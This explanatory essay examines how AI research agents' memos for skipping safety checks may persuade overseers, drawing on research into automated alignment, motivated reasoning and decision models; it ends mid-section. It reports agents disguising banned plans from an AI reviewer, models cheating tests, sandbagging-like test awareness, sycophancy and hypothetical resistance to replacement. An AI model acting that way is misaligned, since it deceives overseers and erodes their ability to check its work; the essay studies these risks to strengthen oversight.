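# Why AI arguments for faster or more ambitious research may find overseers ready to agree

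## How an AI's argument can win because its conclusion is welcome

AI companies do part of their own research with AI research agents, which are systems that plan, run or interpret research with little step-by-step instruction. An agent's overseer is a person with authority to set, stop or change what it works on, from a team lead to a chief executive. Because these agents work in ordinary language, they can argue with their overseers. A counterargument is an AI's case for reversing or loosening an overseer's decision. Some counterarguments may succeed mainly because their conclusion is welcome, meaning that the overseer wanted it to be true before hearing any argument for it. In a company trying to build better models before its rivals do, the conclusion that a run can start now is usually welcome.

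In an invented case, a team lead has delayed a large training run until a safety evaluation of the current model finishes in nine days. The AI research agent that prepared the run sends a two-page memo arguing that the evaluation is redundant. The model has already passed a shorter evaluation, and the agent reports that the two evaluations gave the same verdict on each of the last four models. It adds that the chips will stand idle until the pending evaluation ends. The team lead reads the memo twice, finds no mistake, and starts the run that afternoon.

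The evaluation is a safety check, which is a test, review or waiting period meant to catch danger before research or release continues. The order to wait for it was a small precommitment, a rule set in advance about what evidence will lead to what action. The order also settled the burden of proof, which determines which side must make its case and what happens if neither does. Here, the run would wait if neither side made a case.

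### Three explanations and a test

Perhaps the team lead agreed because the argument was sound. Four matching verdicts out of four are decent evidence that the longer evaluation adds little, and nine days of idle chips are a real loss. A good overseer changes course when given a good reason, even by a machine. Or perhaps the AI's memo was so fluent that it would have persuaded the team lead even if the case had been weak. Or perhaps a middling argument was enough because the team lead had wanted to start for a week and welcomed the conclusion.

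An argument can be sound, persuasive and welcome at once. When a sound argument is also welcome, the overseer reaches the right answer without having tested the argument much. To check soundness, the company could let the full evaluation finish anyway and see whether it finds anything the shorter one missed, though one clean result would prove little. To check persuasiveness, it could have a dull writer set out the same facts and see whether overseers still agree.

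To isolate the effect of a welcome conclusion, we have to ask whether an equally strong argument for more delay would have succeeded. Suppose the agent had instead compared the pending evaluation with an extended version, found that the two disagreed on each of the last four models, and asked for nine more days. That memo would have the same author, length, number of models and days at stake as the original. If overseers act on the memo for starting but send back the memo for waiting with a request for more data, the strength of the evidence and the AI's skill can't explain the difference, because they are the same in both memos.

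The test is hard to run because one team lead's decision about one memo can't show the pattern. It requires many overseers, each randomly assigned one version, or a long record of comparable decisions. People with no stake in the schedule would also have to confirm that the memos are equally strong. Some unequal treatment is reasonable. An overseer may have good prior grounds for thinking the evaluation redundant, or may set a different acceptance threshold (how strong an argument must seem before the overseer acts on it) because one possible mistake would do more harm than the other. But if missing a danger would do far more harm than losing nine days, the overseer should set a higher threshold for the memo that argues for starting, so a lower one would still need explaining.

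### Who oversees the agents

In late 2026, agents do much of the work in AI research, but people still decide its direction. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its researchers use agents, people at the company set research priorities, choose which results to follow up, and make decisions about scaling, pausing and deployment. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People still often steered the agents on longer jobs, intervening at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

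The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports later figures from OpenAI showing that the share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, that agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Part of the rise may be because researchers got better at choosing what to delegate.

Anthropic uses a different measure of the same shift, the share of its AI research and development led by its model Claude. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work itself after a person gives it general instructions and keeps watch. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the measure. The Rundown AI also relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer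 whether to deploy it. In both this example and the invented case, the agent that did the work also writes the account on which a person bases the decision.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the oversight of agents as something to track in its own right. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same release, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and only about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. A separate real-time system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. These systems look for dangerous actions, so they would probably find nothing to block in a polite memo from an AI to a team lead, and the team lead would be the check on it.

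On some questions, an overseer should expect the agent to be right more often than not. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model building into engineering and research, and the company has compared models with its own staff on research. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice of next step in a research session beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. An overseer who dismissed every counterargument on principle would lose a lot of good advice. However, the comparison covers only choosing the next experiment, which is a different problem from deciding whether a safety check can be dropped.

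### Automated alignment research and the need for human judgment

Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, is now partly automated. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception and power seeking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator.

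The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed: (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). It then took a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so that a method couldn't win by improving one and neglecting the others. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The margin overstates the agents' advantage, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Still, giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.

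People chose the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues see refining the methods as human work too. They picked this kind of task partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix works, without relying on a person's judgment. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, they warn that where no such benchmark exists, flawed human judgment can let an automated researcher's errors pass. There is no such benchmark for deciding whether to skip an unfinished safety evaluation, so that decision depends on human judgment.

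Developers want to automate this research anyway, and they have a serious reason, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out in 2025 in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Learning to build superintelligent systems safely may take an enormous amount of work. If AI labour speeds up work on more capable systems while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few, the safety work will fall behind. Carlsmith therefore wants AI that can safely do everything the best human alignment researchers do. He thinks this would be easier to achieve than aligned superintelligence and very useful for achieving it. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its own programme, along with the aim of making AI cheaper for everyone.

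The plan depends on someone being able to tell good research from bad. Developers train models on these judgments, and even when they don't, they need them to see whether a change has helped. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reviewer usually has good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do honest work. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so the reviewer has to rely more on the output itself. An AI's track record helps less than a reviewer might hope, because AI ability is so uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks.

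Judging the output is easiest where a single number shows improvement, harder but workable in ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics constrain the answer, and hardest in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where people can do little except think about the question. The team lead's memo falls into more than one of these categories. The four matching verdicts are data, but whether the next model will resemble the last four is a judgment that no number can settle before the run begins. Carlsmith also observes that developers can try again when a flawed argument spoils a capabilities experiment, but might not get the chance if the flaw is in the case for a dangerous system's safety.

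### What can go wrong without a scheming AI

The AI in the invented case need not be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Carlsmith sets scheming aside for a good part of his essay because automated research can fail even when the AI is not scheming.

A flawed argument for starting early can win even if the agent makes only honest mistakes. The agent may count four matching verdicts and overlook that all four earlier models were smaller. Such mistakes could favour delay as easily as speed. But if overseers closely check memos in favour of delay and approve the others with little scrutiny, they will catch more of the errors that favour delay, and the remaining errors will tend to favour starting early.

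Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to tell people what they want to hear, would bias the memos before anyone reads them. Carlsmith describes it as output that plays to the biases and flaws of whoever evaluates it. In his example, a company asks its AIs for an overall plan to build advanced AI, gets one that fits its own mistaken picture of the technology, and the plan fails. Training could strengthen this tendency if a developer rewards approved memos and approves welcome ones more readily. A sycophantic AI may also never write the memo for delay, which would leave the matched-argument test with nothing to compare in the record of past decisions.

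Agents sometimes build a case to get past a reviewer. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI model that vetted proposals. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern." None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. Disguising a plan is more deliberate than sycophancy, but chasing a benchmark score is very different from pursuing a hidden long-term goal.

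### What the overseer brings

Motivated reasoning is letting the conclusion one wants to reach shape how one weighs the evidence. Psychologists, usually citing Ziva Kunda's 1990 review, distinguish a directional goal, the wish to reach a particular conclusion, from an accuracy goal, the wish to be right whatever the answer. The team lead may have both, sincerely wanting a safe model and also wanting to start on Monday. Even if they are willing to look at the evidence, the directional goal can affect when they stop looking. They might accept the memo in favor of starting after two readings, but spend a week asking about sample size if the memo is in favor of waiting.

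Competitive pressure is the expected loss of money, position or influence if a rival moves first. It can lead to motivated reasoning, but it can also affect a decision without distorting anyone's beliefs. A team lead who says "the evaluation may well find something, but we can't wait nine days" has knowingly accepted a risk, perhaps unwisely. If the same team lead lets the prospect of a nine-day delay convince them that the evaluation will find nothing, that is motivated reasoning. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside because the run starts on the same day in both. They call for different responses, because better evidence might persuade someone who has misjudged the risk but would do little to persuade someone who has already accepted it.

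According to TechSpot, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told the Financial Times that there is a "very competitive race between the leading labs" that favours capability over safety research. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) list profit and national security among the things that drive companies toward powerful autonomous AI, and write that motivated reasoning "may also be at play". They describe a human tendency to think in ways that serve one's interests, including money, power and a favourable picture of oneself, while believing one is doing good.

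Bengio and colleagues cite Kunda for the psychology but present no measurements of AI developers, so they suggest a plausible influence without showing how large it is. The psychology also applies more widely than they use it. A researcher who has spent years warning about AI has a conclusion to protect too, and so does anyone proposing an alternative to the systems now being built, as they do in the same paper. The general psychology doesn't establish which motive is stronger in a given company, or whether it is strong enough to change a decision.

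## How arguments for continuing differ from arguments for caution

In the invented case, the AI research agent would find it much easier to write a strong memo for starting early than one for waiting. It could support starting early with figures such as chip prices, schedules and rivals' release dates, while the case for waiting often rests on something that has not happened and may never happen. Even an overseer with no preference might approve more arguments for speed, because they tend to come with firmer evidence.

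### Costs that appear on an invoice

If the delayed run needs 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, nine idle days cost $4.3 million, and anyone at the company can check the sum. The benefit of waiting has no market price, so the agent would have to estimate how likely the full evaluation is to find a danger that the shorter one missed, how much harm that danger would do, and whether the company would act on the finding.

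Part of the difficulty is that some research is hard to judge. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, though it may still be easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define what they are looking for. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgment of them is "systematically flawed". Adding reviewers then helps little, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

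Capability research mostly aims at things that are easy to measure. Researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model would do something harmful, but they can't safely deploy it to find out. They measure proxies instead, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network or results on weaker models, and then judge how far those results carry over. Someone would have to make that judgment about the team lead's evaluation even if it ran perfectly.

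Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, makes a similar argument using benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, the strongest publicly reported model scored around 20% when the benchmark appeared in 2024, and several models had passed 85% by early 2026. Researchers have no comparable series of scores for a property like not seeking power, which they struggle even to define. A model may also detect that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned it in only about 1%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved modestly more often. A good safety score may therefore partly reflect awareness of the test, whereas Lermen thinks a model can't fake high capability.

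That contrast is slightly overstated. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks, so capability scores also need protection against cheating. Some alignment failures also have good benchmarks, including the ten that Chen and colleagues chose. But the team lead's evaluation matters most for failures that nobody has thought to list, and for those the gap between the two kinds of research remains wide. Both papers are arguments based on other people's results, and neither measures how often the gap leads overseers to make mistakes.

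### When four verdicts count for less than four

The best evidence in the memo was that the two evaluations had agreed on all four models. If they disagreed on one model in five on average, they would still agree on four in a row 41% of the time (0.8⁴). That figure assumes the four models are independent trials, but successive models from one company share data, methods and evaluators, so whatever made the evaluations agree on one model probably helped them agree on the next.

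Bowkis and colleagues warn that adding up evidence with correlated errors could make an overall safety assessment catastrophically wrong, even if each piece of evidence is right. They expect AI agents to make this problem worse because agents share weights and training data. If copies of one model designed the shorter evaluation, ran it and wrote the memo about it, each copy may have missed the same thing.

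They also expect the mistakes that remain in an agent's work to be hard to see. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice. The team lead's two clean readings of the memo are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

All this applies to warnings as well. Five alarming results may amount to only one if they come from variants of the same contrived test, and an agent trained on the approval of nervous reviewers would learn to write convincing warnings. An overseer can check for correlation in a memo for continuing or for caution by asking which of the results could have come out differently, given the others.

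### Daily costs and undated risks

An AI agent arguing against a delay can estimate the money lost each day and name the rival who may benefit, sometimes with a release date. The danger that an evaluation might reveal is of uncertain size, and nobody can say when it would occur. If the team lead rejects the agent's memo on Monday, the agent can honestly resend it on Thursday with a larger figure for money lost, but someone arguing for caution can't claim that the risk has grown in those three days.

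The larger figure is misleading, though, because the argument for starting early is now weaker. The money lost since Monday is gone whatever the team lead decides, and with six days left instead of nine, starting early saves less than it would have.

A rival's release date matters only if nine days would change who releases first and releasing first would change something the company cares about. The vagueness of a risk is not evidence that the risk is small. Some warnings are concrete ("last month's model tried to switch off a monitor"), and some arguments for speed are as vague as any warning. In drug approval, the harm from approving too quickly can be more visible than the harm from delay, because the victims of a bad drug are often easier to identify than the patients who died waiting for a good one.

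### What a skipped check leaves behind

If the run goes well, the next memo will have a fifth data point, in which the company skipped the evaluation and nothing happened. But if skipping a check leads to visible harm one time in 50, a company that skips 20 checks still has a 67% chance of seeing no harm (0.98²⁰). It will then have 20 cases that seem to show the checks were unnecessary.

Completed checks can look just as pointless in hindsight. If the evaluation finds nothing, the nine days spent on it can seem wasted. If it finds a fault and engineers fix it, a sceptic can say that no accident would have happened anyway. People who favour caution can't prove otherwise by pointing to a year of delays without an accident, because that doesn't show that the delays prevented one. Better evidence would come from running the full evaluation on models that the shorter one has already cleared, or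 from near misses, which accident investigators study for this reason.

Science often survives bad judgment because later work exposes it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who believed without good evidence that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced physicists to give up the idea. Such correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, the first clear sign that a safety assessment was too optimistic could be the behaviour of a system that a company deployed because of it.

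### Mistakes that nobody can take back

A company that dislikes how a model behaves can now return to an earlier model, retrain this one or pause. Lermen argues that the company may lose all three options if a misaligned system is far more capable than people, because the system could misrepresent its intentions and resist replacement. If that is right, fast decisions that turned out well in the past offer little reassurance, because the company might be unable to correct even one mistake of this kind.

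The team lead can stop a training run on its third day, so a mistake in starting it early is fairly easy to correct, provided that a bad evaluation result really would lead them to stop it. A mistake in releasing the finished model, or in giving it access to the company's own systems, is much harder to correct. An overseer could therefore sensibly accept a weaker argument in a memo about starting than in one about release. The overseer can check the calendar to see whether the evaluation will finish before the irreversible step.

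Some people who want AI development to continue think that stopping is the irreversible mistake. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous forum post, wolajacy (2026) claims that recent progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that markets scare so easily that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" in which progress came only from slow improvements in chips. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a permanent halt is unlikely because people would not forget a technology this valuable. She also considers the stakes of stopping too much tiny compared with the stakes of stopping too little. Wolajacy's argument requires investors to stay away for many years after a pause ends, which is hard to reconcile with the enormous gains wolajacy expects from the technology. The dispute is also about pausing the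 whole field. A nine-day delay at one company would not scare off the world's investors, and an overseer should be suspicious of a memo that uses this argument against so short a delay.

### The people who die while others wait

The strongest arguments for continuing are about the people a delay would harm, much more than about idle chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so in his view every delay harms people who could have been cured sooner. The same essay still calls for slower growth in capabilities.

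The philosopher Nick Bostrom models this idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares the choice to develop it to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, rather than to Russian roulette.

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, so it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. More generally, launching is better when

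x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The cut-off depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, with no change in quality, it would fall from 97% to 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In this model, launching as soon as possible is usually best when the initial risk is low. Higher risks justify longer waits, typically of a few years. The best wait is shorter if safety research progresses very quickly, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves so little. If the risk is extreme and safety research barely reduces it, it is best never to launch. For many settings, Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly until they have the capability and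 then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. An agent that cited this paper as a reason to drop a pre-deployment check would be roughly reversing its advice.

The argument holds only if superintelligence delivers the cures and ordinary medicine would not deliver them soon anyway. The calculation also counts only the length and quality of existing people's lives, which leaves out the concern many of them have for what happens to the world after them. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work, but he notes that his 2003 paper found very long delays could be worthwhile if those interests count.

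An overseer can't verify most of this, but can check whether the delay at hand would postpone any cure. In the most extreme case, holding back the run for nine days would postpone everything by nine days, and superintelligence would have saved everyone who died in the meantime, about 1.5 million people or one in every 5,400 alive. Even then, the wait would be worth it if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than one in 5,400. So an overseer can't decide from the number of daily deaths alone, and also needs an estimate of what the evaluation is worth, which the memo left out.

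### The careful developer that falls behind

Developers also argue that caution can backfire. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that overall safety may get worse if one developer slows down while less cautious ones carry on. Amodei adds that declining to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique, grants that commercial success is "extremely useful for policy influence" and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

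This argument holds only if the company is more careful than its rivals and stays so under pressure. The company's influence must also depend on being at the front, and the company must use that influence even when doing so is expensive. An overseer inside the company is badly placed to judge whether it is more careful, since people in rival companies presumably believe the same of their own. The overseer can more easily examine what the company has done with its influence so far.

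The overseer can also ask how much of its lead a given delay would use up. In a November forum thread, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, Abu Baker (2026) argued that American developers could slow down for a month without losing their lead over China. A commenter there pointed out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23, scored 162 on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, a level an OpenAI model had first passed on April 23. Nine days is about 5% of that six-month lead. CA23, however, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead by the time it matters. The two estimates may be compatible, because Anthropic's closest competitors are American. Anyone who warns in a memo of losing "the lead" should therefore name the rival. Even then, an index of released models gives little idea of what companies are holding back.

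### Safety research on the strongest models

Another argument for continuing is that researchers can learn how to make powerful AI safe only by studying powerful AI. Carlsmith argues that they will also need AI's help with that work. If both points are right, delaying the next model also delays the safety research that would use it.

The argument that a new model will help safety research holds only if the research needs experiments that current models can't support, the company gives safety researchers enough time and computing power on the new model, and those researchers can check what it produces. An overseer could ask the agent for a list of those experiments and look up how much computing power the safety team received when the previous model arrived. If the list is short or the team received little, the argument mostly supports capability research.

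Checking the output may be the hardest part. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable agents to design more elaborate experiments, which people will find harder to evaluate. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents writing 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Reviewers can judge a result without reading every token, but a stronger model still creates more work for them as it produces more research. People who argue for continuing usually count only the additional research.

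### Whether one company should pause alone

All three arguments appeared in a late 2026 dispute about whether a company should stop even if its rivals don't. On October 31, the essayist Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) criticised a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defines it as the view that careful companies must stop regardless of what others do, their employees should quit, and countries should restrict AI even if other countries keep racing.

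Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. Under Plan C, his fallback if that fails, the most safety-minded companies would get as far ahead as they can, then agree among themselves to pause for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would spend the pause on alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence and, just before less careful rivals catch up, release a system they hope is aligned. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan if a global pause doesn't come in time. A careful company that stopped today would lose the lead that Plan C relies on.

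The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of the remaining hope lies in Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he tentatively expects that reasonable calls for companies to stop will, on balance, help even Plan C.

Plan C works only if the careful companies have a lead, recognise the brink when they reach it, stop there, and learn enough in the time they have gained. An overseer can estimate the lead today, but has to predict whether a company would stop. The best available evidence for that prediction is how the company has treated smaller commitments.

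The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects to the form of the argument, which he says amounts to "we are the good guys", so we should build the dangerous thing first (Vitalik, 2026, *Contra Scott on SURA*). Any developer that trusts itself can reason this way, including the ones Alexander hopes to beat. An overseer can test for this by putting a rival's name in the memo and seeing whether the argument still seems convincing. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one.

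In a November 3 reply to Alexander, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and moves people to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It resumes training if others don't pause in response. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) proposes a similar plan at the national level, in which a country would pause, try hard to negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as possible only if negotiation fails.

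The company loses far less from a pause like this than from the permanent exit that Alexander describes, as long as it can survive on its existing products and make up the lost ground afterwards. Its finance team can assess whether it would survive, and its estimate of its lead can help it judge whether it would catch up. Nobody can check in advance whether rivals would pause too, and finding out is part of the reason to pause.

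Irving also doubts that a company will always find it easier to promise a conditional pause than to pause now. To keep such a promise, it would have to act on ambiguous evidence and guesses about what its rivals will do. "That is not the kind of evidence companies tend to act on," he writes. This is an insider's judgment, and he gives no count of cases, but it fits the differences between the two kinds of argument. Under Plan C, a company would stop at its most valuable moment because of proxies, correlated test results and an estimate of how far behind its rivals are. Meanwhile, its agents could tell it exactly what it would lose each day it stopped.

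Irving's own plan can't avoid ambiguous evidence, since someone has to decide whether the rivals are following. But while the evidence is unclear, a company that has already paused stays paused until someone makes the case for resuming, whereas a company waiting for the last possible moment keeps training until someone makes the case for stopping. Irving has little hope that companies will choose to pause first. In an August interview summarised by Tom Reed, he said that agreement among fewer than ten people could slow AI development, and that the heads of the labs don't want to hear the argument for acting alone.

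## What formal models predict

An overseer who holds a memo arguing for waiting to a higher standard than one arguing for starting may be biased, or may have weighed the consequences correctly. A simple rule from decision theory can distinguish these cases if someone can put numbers on the consequences. Economists have also modelled how hope and competition could each lead people to accept weaker arguments for speed. Hope does this by distorting what people believe, whereas competition can do it even when people judge every risk correctly.

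### The threshold that the costs justify

Suppose an agent's proposal is sound with probability p. If the overseer accepts it, they lose C₁ when it turns out to be unsound, so accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁. If they refuse it, they lose C₂ when it was sound, so refusing has an expected cost of pC₂. Accepting is the better choice when

p > C₁/(C₁ + C₂)

If wrongly accepting a proposal is as bad as wrongly refusing one, the overseer should accept any proposal that is more likely sound than not. If wrongly accepting is nine times as bad, the overseer should accept only proposals that are more than 90% likely to be sound.

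In the invented case, suppose that starting a run the pending evaluation would have stopped does nine times as much harm as waiting nine days for an evaluation that finds nothing. The team lead should then accept the memo for starting only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. A memo for waiting has to clear only 10%, because wrongly accepting it wastes nine days, while wrongly refusing it lets a danger through. These thresholds strongly favour caution. If the run could be stopped on its third day with little loss and the idle chips were very expensive, the same rule could favour speed.

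Bias is a departure from the threshold justified by the harm each kind of error would do, so nobody can detect it without estimating those harms. Motivated reasoning can distort that estimate too. A team lead who wants to start on Monday can keep the same rule but rate the harm of a missed danger at 2 instead of 9, which lowers the threshold from 90% to 67%.

### A hundred proposals in each direction

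An overseer sees only how strong an argument seems, not p, and some bad arguments seem strong. The invented numbers below illustrate how much this matters.

Suppose an agent submits 100 proposals for more speed and 100 for more caution, and half of each group are sound. The perceived strength of each proposal's argument follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the argument is sound or 0 if it is unsound. The overseer accepts a speed proposal if its perceived strength is above 0.5, but accepts a caution proposal only if it is above 1.5.

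| Proposals | Accepted | Accepted but unsound | Refused but sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for speed | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 for caution | 19 | 3 | 35 |

The speed and caution proposals are equally good, but the overseer accepts more than twice as many speed proposals. Anyone who later audited the accepted proposals would get the false impression that the caution proposals were better, because 31% of the accepted speed proposals are unsound, compared with only 18% of the accepted caution proposals. The larger loss is the 35 sound caution proposals that the overseer refused, which a company could find only by keeping and rechecking refused proposals.

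Under these assumptions, the odds that a proposal is sound are e^(x − 0.5) to 1, where x is its perceived strength. The overseer's threshold of 0.5 for speed therefore corresponds to a 50% chance that the proposal is sound, and the threshold of 1.5 for caution corresponds to 73%. These thresholds would make sense if wrongly accepting speed were as harmful as wrongly refusing it, while wrongly accepting caution were 2.7 times as harmful as wrongly refusing it. Either assumption could be reasonable alone. But if the proposals come in pairs about the same delay and the same danger, wrongly accepting speed does the same harm as wrongly refusing caution, and vice versa, so the two probability thresholds should add up to 100%. They add up to 123%, so at least one is wrong, unless changing course itself does significant harm.

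With losses of 9 and 1, the correct threshold for speed proposals would be a strength of about 2.7, and the overseer would accept only two of the 50 sound ones. When good and bad arguments look this similar, a careful overseer gains little from rereading them and much more from a test that would distinguish them.

### The best of five drafts

People rarely write the same memo five times, but an agent can do so in minutes. Suppose it writes five independent drafts of each proposal and submits whichever seems strongest. An unsound speed proposal then fails only if all five drafts fall below 0.5, so it passes 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵), up from 31%. An unsound caution proposal passes 29% of the time, up from 7%. The proportional rise is larger for caution, but the overseer approves 42 of the 50 unsound speed proposals and 15 of the 50 unsound caution proposals.

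The damage comes from the overseer not knowing about the other four drafts. Raising the threshold for speed to about 1.47 would bring the pass rate for unsound proposals back to 31%, while 85% of sound ones would pass, compared with 69% from single drafts. An overseer who knows how many attempts there were can therefore learn more from five than from one.

All this assumes that the drafts are independent. Five drafts by one model probably share most of their strengths and mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller. On the other hand, if training rewards approved memos, some of the selection would happen before the agent starts writing.

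### How hope moves the threshold

The example takes the overseer's thresholds as given. Augias and Barreto (2020), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, derive unequal thresholds from a person's wish to look forward to something good.

Their model has a sender, who wants a receiver to take some action, and a receiver, who decides. The sender chooses a test in advance and has to report the result, whatever it is. Given that result, a good statistician would hold some belief μ. The receiver settles instead on the belief η that maximises

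U(η) − (1/ρ) × C(η, μ)

U is the payoff the receiver can look forward to while holding the belief. C is the mental penalty for straying from the statistician's answer. Augias and Barreto calculate it with a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The number ρ is the receiver's wishfulness. As ρ approaches zero, the penalty outweighs the benefit of self-deception, and the receiver believes what the evidence supports. At higher values, the receiver multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(ρ × payoff) and rescales, which inflates the chance of the best outcome.

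Applied to the invented case, let waiting pay 0, and let starting pay 1 if the evaluation would have found nothing and −9 if it would have found a danger. Without wishfulness, the team lead starts when they are 90% sure that the model is safe. With it, the threshold becomes

(1 − e^(−9ρ)) / (e^ρ − e^(−9ρ))

which is 85% when ρ is 0.1, 60% when ρ is 0.5 and 37% when ρ is 1. Anyone arguing for the delay faces the reverse. To make the team lead wait, they would have to show a danger more likely than 10% if the team lead were realistic, and more likely than 40% if ρ were 0.5.

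The main result is that, in any choice between two actions, wishful thinking favours an action with both the highest possible payoff and the widest spread between its good and bad outcomes. If one action has the highest payoff and the other has the widest spread, strong wishful thinking favours the first and weak wishful thinking favours the second. Persuasion therefore works better when it encourages a gamble with a large upside than when it encourages care. Augias and Barreto apply this to preventive medicine, where the best possible outcome is staying healthy without treatment. In their illustrative example, a realistic patient takes the treatment once the chance of being at high risk passes 27%, but a wishful patient waits until it passes 69%.

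A sender who knows this can offer weaker evidence. If the team lead starts at 50%, the sender's best test wins approval 56% of the time (50/90) from a realistic team lead and 83% of the time from one with ρ at 0.5. Unsound approvals rise from about 6 in 100 cases to 33.

An AI research agent fits the role of sender only loosely, because it can often run several tests and report the most favorable one, which should make persuasion even easier. No one knows ρ for the people who run AI laboratories. The direction of the bias also depends entirely on the payoffs. The same formula would lower the threshold for caution for a researcher known for warning about AI, who would gain most from a delay that turned up a danger. In another application, voters with opposed interests receive identical news and distort it in opposite directions, as a product lead and a safety lead might after reading the same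 memo.

Augias and Barreto also show that a wishful person behaves exactly like a realistic one who is more willing to take risks, so no one can tell from an overseer's decisions alone which of the two they are. Telling them apart requires asking people what they believe as well as what they would do, which psychologists can do in a laboratory.

### Denial that spreads through a company

One hopeful overseer would matter less if colleagues supplied the correction. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, works out when colleagues make the denial worse.

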